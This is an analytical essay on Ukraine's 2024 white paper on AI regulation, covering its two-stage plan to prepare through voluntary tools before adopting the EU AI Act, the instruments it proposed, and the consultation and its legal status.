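# Ukraine's 2024 white paper on AI regulation and its consultation

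## Why the ministry proposed to prepare first and legislate later, 2020 to June 2024

The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), from the Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra), is a consultation document of about thirty pages on how the country should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The ministry presented it on 25 June 2024, in the third year of Russia's full-scale invasion and two years after Ukraine became a candidate for European Union (EU) membership.

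Under the ministry's plan, the state would pass no AI law for the first two or three years. It would offer companies voluntary tools, such as guidance and codes of conduct, to prepare them for later duties. Ukraine would then adopt a law modelled on the EU AI Act, and some parts of the Ukrainian law could take effect later than others. The ministry calls this move from voluntary tools to binding law its bottom-up approach. In the ministry's announcement, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024), deputy minister Oleksandr Bornyakov called it a "soft approach" and explained that drastic moves might slow the sector down.

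The Ukrainian original, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні* (2024), lists Hordii Rumiantsev as the person responsible for the text (the English translation misspells his first name as "Hodii"). The US Agency for International Development (USAID) supported the work through a project on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and another on digital transformation, which it ran with UK Dev, the British government's development programme. A disclaimer attributes the views in the paper to the author.

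### The EU AI Act

The law that Ukraine would copy, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, places heavier duties on AI systems that pose greater risks. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. The next tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rates people's credit or decides on their welfare benefits. Their makers must manage risks, check data quality, document the system and allow for human oversight. A third tier requires transparency, so a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk and face almost no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

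The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that place a system on the EU market or whose systems produce output for use there. A Kyiv company that sells recruitment software in Warsaw must therefore comply with the Act, regardless of Ukrainian law. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Origins of the two-stage approach

In 2020 and 2021, Ukraine took part in the Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was set up to assess whether Europe needed legal rules on AI and could agree on them. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A successor committee, again with a Ukrainian delegation, drafted the Council's Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the ministry, governments at first debated ethical advice and the use of existing law,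 but by the end of this period many were convinced that they needed binding rules.

Ukraine had little AI regulation of its own to build on. The government approved a Concept for the development of AI in December 2020. In 2025, *Інформаційна довідка щодо тенденцій правового регулювання технологій штучного інтелекту*, a briefing by the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, still described that Concept as the extent of the country's regulation of AI.

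Public debate began only in 2023. The ministry's expert committee of businesspeople, scientists and educators held a strategy session with Ukrainian AI companies and helped write the roadmap, according to the ministry's *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023). Participants in these discussions also considered relying on existing law with no special act. The ministry presented the roadmap on 6 October 2023. Less than four weeks later, Ukraine signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain. The ministry cites the declaration in support of its approach, but it had already published that approach when Ukraine signed, and a general call for safe and responsible AI would be compatible with most kinds of regulation.

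The roadmap, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні*, is a set of slides that already contains most of the white paper's structure: the two stages and their length, nearly all the voluntary tools, the wish to learn from other countries' mistakes, and the refusal to mix EU rules with rules from elsewhere. In 2024 the ministry added mainly arguments. For example, the white paper explains why a law would fail without a regulator, while the slides mention that the state needs time to set one up. The white paper also adds figures on the AI market, a passage on defence, a legal advice platform and an offer of cooperation to the large AI companies.

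The white paper keeps three of the roadmap's five goals: competitive business, human rights and European integration. It drops the goal of building Ukraine's brand as a digital nation and treats self-regulation as a tool instead of a goal. Under the roadmap, the law would come once companies had their tools and existing protections for citizens had become insufficient. In the white paper, the ministry drops this condition and treats a binding law as settled. By then, EU officials had told Ukraine at a meeting in April 2024 that it should not wait for membership before bringing the EU's AI Act into national law.

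### The case for delay

The ministry reasons that each safeguard for human rights adds an obligation for whoever builds or uses AI, so no scheme can fully protect both rights and innovation. It presents its plan as one way to balance the two.

The ministry also argues that Ukraine would start "almost from scratch" in regulating AI, because AI in its present form had no offline precursor. Lawmakers who wrote rules for online commerce, by contrast, could draw on long-standing rules for ordinary trade, and data protection law developed over the years in which card files gave way to databases. The ministry calls the idea of being one of the first countries to regulate AI "somewhat bold and misguided" and would rather learn from other people's mistakes.

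This part of the case is weaker because Ukraine planned to copy the EU's AI Act in the second stage, and the EU had already done most of the difficult drafting. Ukraine could still learn how the Act works in practice by waiting, but two or three years is a short time for that. When the EU adopted the Act, it postponed most of the Act's duties until August 2026.

The ministry makes a better argument about enforcement. Uses of AI change quickly and recur, and the ministry believes that a ban and the right to go to court do not stop them. If a system discriminates against a group, a court ruling for one member does not protect the others unless an authority can order the system halted in time. The ministry compares this with online images of child sexual abuse, where the child is victimized again each time someone views the material and court-ordered removal comes too late. It adds that one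 unfair automated decision can damage a person's rights in other areas of life.

The law needs a regulator, and a regulator needs money, specialists and its own founding law. The ministry thought it extremely unlikely that Ukraine could provide these in wartime. It pointed out that the British government intended to spend £10 million just on strengthening existing regulators for work on AI, and held that Ukraine could not find a comparable sum or even a proportional one. Without a working regulator, the state could not track all the offenders, let alone fine them. The ministry concluded that introducing the EU rules immediately after their adoption was "virtually impossible".

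The British figure gives this argument little support. It is the cost of adding capacity to existing bodies, and the ministry gives no estimate for Ukraine. Ukraine's economy was roughly a twentieth the size of Britain's in 2023, so a proportional sum would be about half a million pounds. Foreign donors, who supported the white paper, could plausibly have covered that. The shortage of specialists and the time needed to establish an authority look like harder constraints.

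The lack of a regulator is also a problem for the first stage. If a ban without one fails to stop repeated violations, voluntary guidance will hardly do better. The ministry partly concedes this when it writes of such guidance that "we do not currently have a better tool". It argues that companies that prepare early will release safer products, and that this will protect people more than penalties the state cannot impose. It also reminds companies that existing law still binds them in the meantime, including a person's right under data protection law to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences.

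### The case for following the EU

Delaying legislation still left the ministry to choose a regulatory model. It considered the approach of Britain and Japan, neither of which had a general AI law in mid-2024, and rejected it.

EU accession is the ministry's main consideration. A candidate country must align its law with EU law, and the ministry sees "no moral right" to write conflicting rules that benefit one part of the digital economy but obstruct a goal for which Ukrainians are dying. It reports that only some of the businesses it consulted were sceptical of the EU AI Act, but gives no numbers. It also expects the Act to be among the most effective protections of human rights in the world, though no authority had enforced the Act when the ministry made that forecast.

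The economic argument relies on the Brussels effect, legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the tendency of companies to follow EU standards everywhere because the EU market is too large to give up. The ministry gives the example of a company that sells a product in the EU and in two markets with laxer rules. Adapting the product and the company's procedures to each market costs more than building everything to the EU standard, so the company applies the EU rules in all three. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, also believed that identical legal regimes would ease cooperation with European partners and attract investment, according to *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap*, a report by the state news agency Ukrinform.

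The Brussels effect justifies less than the ministry claims. A company in Lviv that sells an AI system in Germany must comply with the EU Act whether or not Ukraine copies it. A Ukrainian copy would mainly affect companies that sell at home or outside the EU, and it would add to their costs. The ministry argues that EU companies will avoid Ukrainian partners that don't comply with the Act, because a joint product could then lead to penalties. This is a good reason for a Ukrainian supplier to comply, and for the state to help it do so, but a weaker reason to bind other companies.

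The ministry cites its own study of Ukraine's "AI ecosystem" as evidence that Ukrainian business concentrates on international markets. It carried out the study with the AI community AI HOUSE and the investment group Roosh, and published the results a week before the white paper, in *Ukraine ranks second in the number of AI companies* (2024). Of the companies in the sample, 94 (43 per cent) had their headquarters in Ukraine and the other 125 (57 per cent) were foreign. On a separate count, 34 (15 per cent) made joint AI products or components for other companies' AI products. The ministry contrasts Ukraine with Britain and Japan, which it says can legislate for their own needs because they have large domestic markets and no accession commitments.

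The inference is weak, because the address of a head office does not show where the customers are. Ukrinform's *Ukraine is second in Central and Eastern Europe* reports, from the same study, that 76 per cent of 243 AI companies started in Ukraine or had Ukrainian founders abroad. If the two counts cover the same companies, more than half of the 125 "foreign" ones have Ukrainian roots. The technology site dev.ua quotes a ministry analysis that blames the low number of AI investments in Ukraine on the invasion and on Ukrainian founders registering their companies abroad.

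Much of the Ukrainian IT industry's export revenue comes from outside Europe. The United States was the largest buyer in 2024, with 37.2 per cent of exports, according to the central bank data in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's IT exports in 2024 decrease by 4.2%*. All the EU countries together took 35.8 per cent, according to Odessa Journal's *7 countries that generated the highest revenue for Ukrainian IT in 2024*. Malta and Cyprus accounted for 14 percentage points of that, probably more because companies are registered there than because people use the software there. AI companies may differ from the rest of the industry, but headquarters figures cannot show whether they do.

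The count also has problems. The two groups add up to 219 companies, but the study's headline number is 243. UkrINTEI's *AI-екосистема України*, a summary from a state institute for scientific information, describes a poll of 350 specialists and 42 educators, managers and investors, along with data from rankings, but mentions no poll of companies. Kyiv Post doubted whether some of the firms in the study, such as the digital bank Monobank and the education platform Preply, were AI companies. It also noted that the study valued Preply at $440.8 billion, while other sources put its value in the millions.

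The figures show an industry with strong foreign ties, but they would support paying attention to American rules about as well. EU accession alone is enough to support the ministry's conclusion, because a state that expects the EU Act to apply on its territory one day gains little from first building a different system and then dismantling it.

### The exclusion of defence

The ministry left defence out of both stages. The roadmap's slides do not mention defence, but in his foreword to the white paper Fedorov wrote that Ukraine should introduce more AI products that help fight the enemy and should not limit them. The invasion had already made the government and private companies more willing to experiment, and *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* links that willingness to the faster use of AI in combat.

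The ministry argues that national rules on military AI would restrict Ukraine but not Russia, leaving Ukraine worse off. In its view, only international humanitarian law could make the responsible use of military AI effective, through a new convention or changes to existing ones. Russia could refuse to sign a convention or could break it, so the ministry also asks for an effective oversight mechanism.

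The International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* notes that the exclusion is consistent with the exemptions in the EU AI Act, Ukraine's model. However, the EU exempts only systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The ministry refers to the "defence sector" without explaining how it would treat, for example, a face recognition program sold to both the police and the army.

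The strongest objection to excluding defence from regulation comes from research on defence itself. In *Addressing the Legal Gaps in AI Regulation for National Security*, Semenenko, Kirsanov and colleagues (2025) compared Ukrainian legislation with that of other countries and used case studies and expert interviews. They found weaknesses in the law on AI in defence cybersecurity, and they proposed new legislation and a method for assessing risks. The ministry writes of "regulation (restriction)" as if the two were the same, whereas Semenenko and colleagues treat legal rules as a way to secure the defence sector's own systems. A duty to test such a system against intrusion before soldiers rely on it would not give Russia an advantage. Because the study is about cybersecurity, it does not refute the ministry's argument against one-sided limits on weapons, but that argument does not justify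 excluding the whole sector.

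## What the white paper proposed before any law

### Grades of impact

For the first stage, the ministry proposed a questionnaire rather than a list of risk categories. It would grade an AI product's impact on human rights as low, medium or high. Private companies could use it, and so could public bodies that make or use AI. The white paper contains no sample questions and doesn't define the grades. It mentions "unacceptable risks" only in connection with the later law. The first-stage assessments would show officials how many products of each grade were on the market and help them decide what to restrict or ban.

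The grades resemble the tiers of the EU AI Act, but a product's tier under the Act depends mainly on its use. The Act lists the practices it bans and most of the uses it treats as high-risk. The ministry's grade would instead depend on someone's judgement of the harm a particular product might do.

A company with a "high" grade would not know whether the EU's AI Act treated its product as high-risk or banned it, since the scale has no grade above high. "Medium" has no counterpart in the Act. A shop's chatbot might get a low grade and still fall under the Act's transparency rules. The Act also covers dangers to health and safety, so software that keeps a lift from falling can be high-risk even if a human rights questionnaire reveals no problems. A company also could not learn from its grade which duties fall on the maker of a system and which on its user, or whether the separate rules for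 general-purpose models apply.

### HUDERIA

The ministry planned to adapt a foreign method to Ukrainian conditions rather than write its questionnaire from scratch. It announced that Ukraine would join a pilot of a method that the Council of Europe's committee on AI was preparing. The white paper does not name this method, but the ministry's roadmap calls it HUDERIA, an assessment of risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wrote the original proposal. The committee did not adopt the method until November 2024, five months after the white paper appeared.

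The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides an assessment into four parts, beginning with an analysis of the system in its context. The assessors describe its purpose and the people it may affect. They then look for conditions that make harm more likely, such as a history of discrimination in the sector, gaps in the training data or poor training of the staff who will use the system. They judge each possible harm by four variables:

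- scale: how serious the harm would be
- scope: how many people it would affect, and for how long
- reversibility: how far those people could return to their earlier situation
- probability: how likely the harm is

If the assessors find that harm is unlikely or insignificant, they can end the assessment. They can also conclude that nobody should build the system, for instance because an existing procedure would solve the problem with less risk.

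For riskier systems, the assessors can consult the people affected, especially those most at risk or with little say in the design. They then examine the harms again in more detail. They write a plan for reducing them, starting with the most severe and likely, and consider how people could obtain redress. They repeat the assessment when the system or its surroundings change.

HUDERIA is not binding, and it has no fixed grades and no formula for combining the four variables. The Council lets users calculate a score, draw up a matrix or rely on their own judgement. To assign its three grades, the ministry would need a rule for comparing, for example, a system that slightly harms a million people with one that ruins the lives of ten. Neither HUDERIA nor the white paper provides one. The white paper also uses "impact" and "risk" interchangeably, although a severe impact can be very unlikely.

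In a June 2025 guide for developers, the ministry condensed HUDERIA into five steps, the four parts plus regular review. It told developers to rate each risk as low, medium or high, but the steps still contain no rule for combining these ratings into one for the whole product.

Leslie and Klymchuk's *From Treaty to Practice* describes the pilot, which ran in 2024 and 2025. Each company worked with a mentor who focused on legal issues. The products included a video analytics platform, a fitness app, a career planning tool and a program that fills in doctors' reports. Participants asked for basic training in human rights and for more concrete examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups. These requests support the ministry's warning in the white paper that assessing AI is harder and costlier than assessing the processing of personal data, and that companies would need the state's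 help.

The participants also saw a need for a separate tool or guidance on complying with the EU AI Act. The ministry had promised that its tools would let a company judge whether it complied with the Act and how large any penalties might be. Klymchuk advises Ukraine's deputy minister, and Leslie's university helped develop HUDERIA, so neither had a motive to exaggerate the method's gaps.

The ministry added HUDERIA to its sandbox's services in August 2025. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* describes a further project meant to produce simpler assessment tools, document templates and a prototype that uses AI to help with evaluation.

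### Tools for preparing companies

The impact assessment was also to be the entry point to the regulatory sandbox, where companies would develop or test products under state supervision. In June 2024 the ministry was already working on a sandbox for AI, blockchain and other new technologies. State experts would check an AI product against all the requirements of the future law, not only for its impact on human rights, and would use the EU AI Act as their standard.

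The ministry did not expect to have room for everyone, so it would admit mainly products with a medium or high impact. It would also consider their social significance and give some preference to startups and other small and medium-sized firms. The experts would then spend their time on the products that could do the most harm, and officials would learn to evaluate such products before Ukraine had a regulator. But a company would have a reason to grade its product's impact higher to win a place, or lower to reassure customers. The ministry promised to help with the assessment but did not say who would confirm the result.

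It is also unclear what a company would receive on leaving the sandbox. In the EU, the authority that runs a sandbox gives participants written proof of their work on request, and other authorities must take it into account in the company's favour. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith are also protected from administrative fines under the Act. The white paper mentions no such document or protection, and a Ukrainian ministry could not bind a German regulator to honour either.

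For companies that did not get into the sandbox, the ministry planned a legal advisory platform. A company would assess its product's impact and receive recommendations based on the result. Its own lawyers or compliance staff would carry them out, or a law firm would help free of charge. The platform could serve more companies than the sandbox, but it would not provide supervision. It also depended on free help from law firms, and the white paper named no firm that had promised this help. The ministry left the platform out of its diagram of the first stage.

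The voluntary labelling of AI systems would be open to any developer. "Labelling" here means a public description of a system, not a mark on AI-generated pictures or text. The developer fills in a web form and receives a visual label for the product's website, and anyone can read the answers as open data. A label can cover seven elements:

- training data: how people annotated the data
- algorithms: how the main components work and what risks they bring
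- decision space: the range of decisions the system can produce
- privacy: the measures that protect personal data
- monitoring: how people check the automatic results
- interpretation: further information that helps to explain the results
- bias: the measures that reduce it

The developer chooses how much to disclose, which protects trade secrets. In the Ukrainian original, the ministry writes only that a label "may" consist of these elements.

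The ministry compares its labels to those on food, but food law prescribes what a label must contain, and inspectors can check whether it is accurate. Two AI labels could differ so much in detail that a buyer could not compare the products, and a developer could list its measures against bias without publishing any error rates. The ministry partly concedes this, writing that a label is not a certificate or permit and only indicates that the developer has voluntarily made the system more transparent.

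### Soft law and the portal

Recommendations and codes of conduct were meant to guide companies until a law existed. General recommendations would address problems common to most uses of AI, perhaps with separate versions for the public and private sectors. Sectoral recommendations would cover fields such as journalism, health care and law enforcement, and guidance for the media was already available when the white paper came out. The recommendations would set out what companies and public bodies should consider when building or using AI. The ministry expected to update them and keep them after the law took effect, because no law can answer every question in every field. They would be voluntary, and the ministry did not regard them as a substitute for binding rules.

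Codes of conduct would go a step further, because companies would publicly commit themselves. The ministry offered to draft a code if the industry asked for one. It relied on signatories' concern for their reputation to make them comply, but that works only if outsiders hear about violations, and the ministry had no power to demand reports. It suggested voluntary reports or quarterly meetings of the signatories, both of which would rely on companies to report on themselves, and asked readers for other ideas. A company with no reputation for responsibility to protect could decline to sign.

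The Responsible AI Centre was to be a website. Companies would use it to assess a product, create a label, sign a code or apply to the sandbox. The public would find the recommendations, news about the coming law, a course on using AI safely and advice on protecting themselves against its misuse. The ministry's sketch of the site does not include a complaints form.

### An illustration: automated hiring

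The white paper names automated hiring, state aid and loans as areas where biased AI can seriously affect people's lives. It does not show how the tools would apply to a hiring system, so the following case is only an illustration.

A Kyiv company with twenty employees might build a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and train it on the past decisions of a client that has mostly hired men. The program could then discriminate against women. Amazon shut down a CV-review program for that reason. *Human Rights in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Shadska, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2024), a data protection guide produced with the ministry and the Ombudsman's office, cites the case.

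The company begins with the impact assessment. An unfair rejection can deprive someone of a job, the program may screen thousands of people, and by the time anyone notices a mistake, another applicant will have the post. The training data also make bias likely. The company would probably grade the program's impact as high, and as a small firm with a high-impact product, it would have a good chance of getting into the sandbox. There, experts would examine its data, documentation and human oversight, all of which the EU AI Act regulates for recruitment software. If the sandbox were full, the advisory platform might recommend comparing the program's results for men and women, and a law firm might help with the paperwork.

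On the label, the company would describe its training data and say whether a recruiter looks at each rejection. It could leave out the results of its bias tests. It could also follow the general recommendations and sign a code that commits it to equal treatment.

A company that did all this carefully would probably have a fairer program and an easier start in Warsaw. But it could also stop after the assessment, or never begin, and still sell the program in Ukraine. A woman the program rejects might never find out it exists. None of the tools would entitle her to an explanation or require anyone to reconsider her application.

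### The offer to large AI platforms

The ministry also wanted agreements with the large AI companies. It borrowed the idea of the trusted flagger from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A user who believed AI had violated someone's rights would complain to a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation (NGO), which would check whether the case broke the platform's terms of use. The NGO would reject unfounded complaints and send the rest directly to the platform, which would review them before ordinary complaints. Two digital rights groups, Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, had agreed in principle to take part. The white paper does not mention any platform agreeing to do so, and it describes the scheme as an open call.

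Users could get faster answers, and platforms would have fewer baseless complaints to handle. But in the EU, a public authority appoints trusted flaggers and platforms have a legal duty to give their notices priority, whereas the Ukrainian scheme would depend on contracts. The NGO would apply the platform's own rules, the platform would decide, and the white paper provides for no appeal.

The ministry wrote that four agreements, with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Google, could cover about 84 per cent of possible human rights violations. The number comes from a chart by the research firm IoT Analytics that has nothing to do with human rights. It gives the four companies' shares of the world market for generative AI models and platforms in 2023, which were 39, 30, 8 and 7 per cent. Together they make 84, and all other companies have the remaining 16. (The ministry writes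 of five major players but names only four.)

Harm depends on what people do with a system, not on its market share. One program that wrongly cuts off welfare payments can do more damage than millions of requests for recipes. The chart also covers only generative AI, so it omits many programs that score borrowers or recognise faces. In a Kantar survey reproduced in the white paper, about as many Ukrainians had used face recognition (34 per cent) as ChatGPT (33 per cent). Someone who wants to make deepfakes can also avoid the large platforms by downloading a free model.

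Even a violation involving one of the four companies could go unreported under the scheme. The hiring firm in the illustration might build its program on an OpenAI model. The rejected applicant would have no account with OpenAI and probably wouldn't know its model was involved, so she would be unlikely to think of complaining about a breach of its terms.

### The dispute over voluntary tools

Voluntary tools give people no remedy against a company that ignores those tools. The ministry expected citizens to raise this objection and ask how anyone would guarantee their safety. It replied in part that the state could not enforce an early law. It expected people to gain more if companies had time to prepare.

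The ministry offers no evidence for this, and the benefit depends on which companies take part. Careless companies have the least reason to do so. An early law would also have given victims a law to rely on in court, and a lawsuit can help the person who wins it even if it does not stop repeated violations.

The other part of the reply is that data protection law continues to apply. According to Shadska and colleagues, that law protects Ukrainians from automated decisions with legal consequences and also lets them ask how automated processing of their data works, object to the processing, and complain to the supervisory authority or a court. The ministry is therefore correct that the first stage would not be a legal vacuum, though Shadska and colleagues add that the law does not account for the specifics of AI.

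The rejected applicant would first have to find out that a program had ranked her. The employer could then argue that refusing someone an interview has no legal consequences, or that a recruiter made the decision. Shadska and colleagues warn that people often accept a system's results without using their own judgement. They recommend a proper human review even when a decision is only partly automated, but their guide is only advice.

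The ministry's 2025 guide lists access to a remedy among the rights that AI can endanger. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that refuses loans without clear reasons or any chance to appeal. The guide advises developers to let people request a review of their systems' decisions, but this is again voluntary.

The ministry defended its voluntary tools by comparing them with a comprehensive AI law that would need a new regulator. Parliament could also have taken the smaller step of adding a clear right to an explanation and a human review to the data protection law, which the Ombudsman already supervises. This would have required more staff at the Ombudsman's office, but no new authority in wartime. The white paper does not discuss this option.

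## The consultation and the responses on record

### What the ministry asked

The white paper was open to comment for three months from publication, until about 25 September 2024, and the ministry could extend the period. Anyone could email the ministry comments in any format or fill in an online form. The ministry hoped to hear from other government bodies, businesses, academics and civil society. It promised to revise the white paper in response, and expected the final version to become a shared guideline for the state and business that would make the rules predictable for years ahead.

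The white paper has no list of questions, and its specific requests all concern the voluntary tools. The ministry asked for ideas on how to check whether companies follow a voluntary code of conduct. It invited more NGOs to volunteer as trusted flaggers by replying to the white paper. It was also willing to change its proposed complaints scheme for the large AI platforms, or to consider other ways of protecting their users.

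The ministry did not ask whether Ukraine needed an AI law or whether the EU was the right model. At the meeting in April 2024, EU officials had told Ukraine that the Council of Europe's convention could not replace the EU AI Act. The Ukrainian original, but not the English translation, adds that transposing the Act was in effect the only option. But the EU had set no dates for Ukraine's rules to take effect, so comments could still have influenced the length of the first stage. The ministry did not ask about that either, though respondents could raise it.

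### Earlier consultations

Before publication, the ministry consulted specialists in AI, ethics and law, as well as the expert committee that wrote the roadmap. It also presented its approach to national delegations on the Council of Europe's AI committee, representatives of EU institutions, European think tanks and leading NGOs, and received feedback from them. The ministry writes that involving all sides let it find the right balance of interests. Readers cannot check this, because the white paper does not explain what each group wanted. The only outside view the white paper reports in any detail is the EU's position.

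The ministry's claim that only some businesses were sceptical of the EU rules is similarly hard to assess, because the ministry names no companies and does not describe how it consulted them. According to the original, most businesses regard this part of the plan "with understanding", which is weaker than support, since a company can understand why a candidate country must adopt EU rules and still wish the country didn't have to. The ministry adds that this attitude depends largely on understanding the nature of the Ukrainian AI market, which comes close to treating scepticism as a misunderstanding.

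Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), the two digital rights groups that had agreed in principle to act as trusted flaggers, were already involved when the consultation opened. They could still criticise the plan but were also prospective partners in it.

### The Kantar polling

The ministry also cited a Kantar survey in which 45 per cent of respondents thought Ukraine needed a law on AI, 14 per cent opposed one and 41 per cent were undecided. Support was higher among people with above-average means (53 per cent) and people with higher education (51 per cent).

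The white paper gives neither a date nor a sample size for this result. It does describe two online Kantar surveys from April and October 2023. Each covered 1,000 people aged 18 to 55 in cities of 50,000 or more, and excluded occupied territory and combat zones. If Kantar used the same design for the question about a law, the result leaves out everyone over 55 and everyone in villages and small towns.

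Supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one but were not a majority. Respondents may also have had different technologies in mind. In the January 2024 survey, 54.3 per cent said they did not use AI, yet 57 per cent had used a chatbot service. Many probably do not think of a customer service chatbot as AI, though some may have stopped using chatbots or answered only one of the questions.

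The poll also does not show whether respondents preferred the ministry's plan or an earlier law, since the reported question was whether a law was needed, not when. Another result could support moving faster. Only 19.6 per cent of respondents thought they could recognise a text written by AI, while 34.1 per cent said they trusted such texts. The ministry concluded that there was a significant risk of manipulation. A duty to disclose AI-generated text would address part of that risk, but the first stage does not include one.

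### Legal status

In a disclaimer, the ministry calls the white paper "analytical material" and says it is not an analytical document of public policy under Ukraine's law on law-making, which parliament adopted in August 2023. The law gives "white paper" a specific meaning, which parliament's research service explains in *Путівник по законодавству*, a guide to the documents used in lawmaking. Such a white paper starts from an assessment of the effects of several options, then sets out a strategy for solving the problem through a bill and the bill's main provisions. If the concept for a law builds on a white paper, the drafters must take the white paper into account and submit it with the bill.

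The ministry's paper discusses alternatives but contains no formal impact assessment and does not set out the provisions of a bill, so it would not have met the legal definition even without the disclaimer. The guide still lists it as a sample white paper.

Others also treated the white paper as official policy. Oleh Dubno's presentation *UkrAIne* (2025), which is on the Ukrainian Bar Association's website, calls it a "public policy document" and a basis for the future Ukrainian version of the EU AI Act, and describes the two-stage plan as "our vision". Ukraine's national contact point for the OECD calls it a "key AI policy framework" in the database entry *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025). These descriptions don't contradict the disclaimer, because "policy document" has a broader meaning in everyday use than in law, but they gave the paper an authority that the ministry had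 declined to give it legally.

The disclaimer made little difference to whether the ministry had to report on the comments it received. According to *Lawmaking on New Foundations*, an analysis by the Ukrainian think tank Agency for Legislative Initiatives, most of the law on law-making will not take effect until 12 months after martial law ends.

A separate law on public consultations would be more relevant. Internews Ukraine's *Verkhovna Rada adopted the Law "On Public Consultations"* explains that it obliges public authorities to analyse all proposals and prepare a detailed public report on the results. Parliament adopted it on 20 June 2024, five days before the ministry presented the white paper. The president signed it on 17 October, after the three-month comment period had ended, according to the Centre of Policy and Legal Reform's commentary *Recently Signed Public Consultations Law*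 (2024). This law, too, will take effect only 12 months after the end of martial law.

Until then, a government regulation, Procedure No. 996, governs consultations. *Lawmaking on New Foundations* criticises it for not requiring consultation on every legal act that the executive drafts. The white paper was not a draft legal act, so it probably fell outside the mandatory rules. If so, only the ministry's own promise committed it to producing a revised version.

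The new law, once in force, may not guarantee a consultation on the future AI bill either. CPLR objects that the final text does not require members of parliament to consult the public on bills they propose. Ministries already send some drafts to parliament through members, partly because members face fewer requirements, and ministries could send the AI bill the same way.

### Responses and the missing final version

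Searches found no published summary of the responses and no final version of the white paper. They also found no formal submissions to the consultation, including from Digital Security Lab or the European Business Association, a business group in Ukraine. Organisations may have replied, since an email or a completed form would become public only if the sender or the ministry published it.

Later references to the white paper also suggest that the ministry never issued a final version. The OECD entry, which the national contact point updated on 25 December 2025, describes the 2024 paper but mentions no revision or consultation results. In May 2026, the ministry's web page *Regulation* still presented the June 2024 paper as the outline of Ukraine's approach. A final version would probably have replaced it there.

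The ministry had described the final version as an important part of the first stage because it would reflect an agreement between the state and business. The consultation version shows only what the ministry wanted before it read the replies. A company reading it in 2026 cannot tell whether anyone objected to the length of the first stage or whether the ministry found a better way to monitor codes of conduct.

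### Commentary by lawyers and researchers

Public commentary on the white paper is easier to find, but none of the following texts is a submission to the consultation. Some lawyers mainly passed on the ministry's plan. Sergiy Barbashyn, who chairs the NextGen group of the Ukrainian National Bar Association, described Ukraine's experience to foreign colleagues at a young lawyers' event in London on 26–29 September 2024, just after the three-month consultation ended. The association's report on his talk, *AI regulation in Ukraine* (2024), presents the white paper as a source of practical tools for businesses.

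Parliament's research service was more critical in its 2025 briefing. It called the white paper timely and necessary, but stressed that it only set out the ministry's vision and proposed an approach. It contrasted the paper with the EU's white paper on AI, which drew more than 1,200 individual responses to an online questionnaire as well as written contributions. The EU had also presented its paper together with a data strategy, which the service took as a sign of coherent digital policy.

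The European Commission gathered the responses after publishing its white paper in February 2020, much as the ministry planned to do, although the service describes the EU consultation as part of the paper's preparation. The number of replies is therefore weak evidence of how carefully either document was prepared, and the EU also has about ten times Ukraine's population. The more useful difference is that the Commission published the results, so outsiders could see who had replied and what they wanted.

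The briefing also compares Ukraine with India, which has no general AI law and relies on policy documents and sector-specific rules. For example, India's securities regulator requires market participants to report their use of AI and machine learning. The service considers India's experience useful for Ukraine, especially for writing a national AI strategy, but still concludes that Ukraine needs a basic AI law in line with the EU AI Act. Among other things, it wants the law to keep AI under human control as far as possible and to prohibit hidden manipulation of people's behaviour.

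The service does not say how soon parliament should pass such a law, so it takes no position on the two or three years of preparation. It wants parliament to improve related legislation at the same time, starting with the personal data protection law, which it says needs to be brought up to EU standards.

Oleksandr Kozhukhar and Mykhailo Petrenko, of the Kyiv law firm Avellum, were more favourable. Writing for the International Bar Association in March 2026, they called the bottom-up approach pragmatic, citing the speed of technological change, Ukraine's circumstances and uncertainty about the EU AI Act. The EU was then considering changing the Act as part of a package to simplify its digital rules. That uncertainty strengthens the case for delay. In 2024 the ministry had argued that Ukraine should learn from others' mistakes, but it had little evidence that the Act would need correcting.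 By 2026, a country that had copied the Act immediately might have had to amend its copy. This supports waiting to copy the detailed rules, but it doesn't justify leaving people without a right to have an automated decision reviewed.

### The 2026 consultation on the AI strategy

Two years after the white paper, the ministry held a consultation whose results it did publish. From 15 to 30 June 2026, it invited comments on a draft government order to approve an AI strategy until 2030 and a plan to carry it out in 2026–2028. The only respondent was TELAS, an association of Ukrainian telecoms operators. The ministry's report lists the association's three proposals, with the decision on each, the reasons for any refusal and the revised wording.

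The ministry accepted two of the proposals. It added the dependence of state information resources on foreign cloud infrastructure to the strategy's list of main threats, which already included unstable energy supplies and the loss of skilled people. It also added that the future AI regulator should not duplicate the powers of other public bodies.

TELAS also wanted the strategy's section on the "agentic state", the ministry's plan for using AI agents in government, to say that developing state platforms must not lead to a state monopoly. The ministry refused, saying that competition was outside the strategy's scope and that existing law already made the Antimonopoly Committee responsible for it. It added that the new infrastructure was meant to improve government processes and public services, not to do business or restrict private companies. This does not fully answer the concern, because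 a free state service can drive out private competitors even if nobody intends it to. The ministry's reasons are public, so TELAS and others can dispute them.

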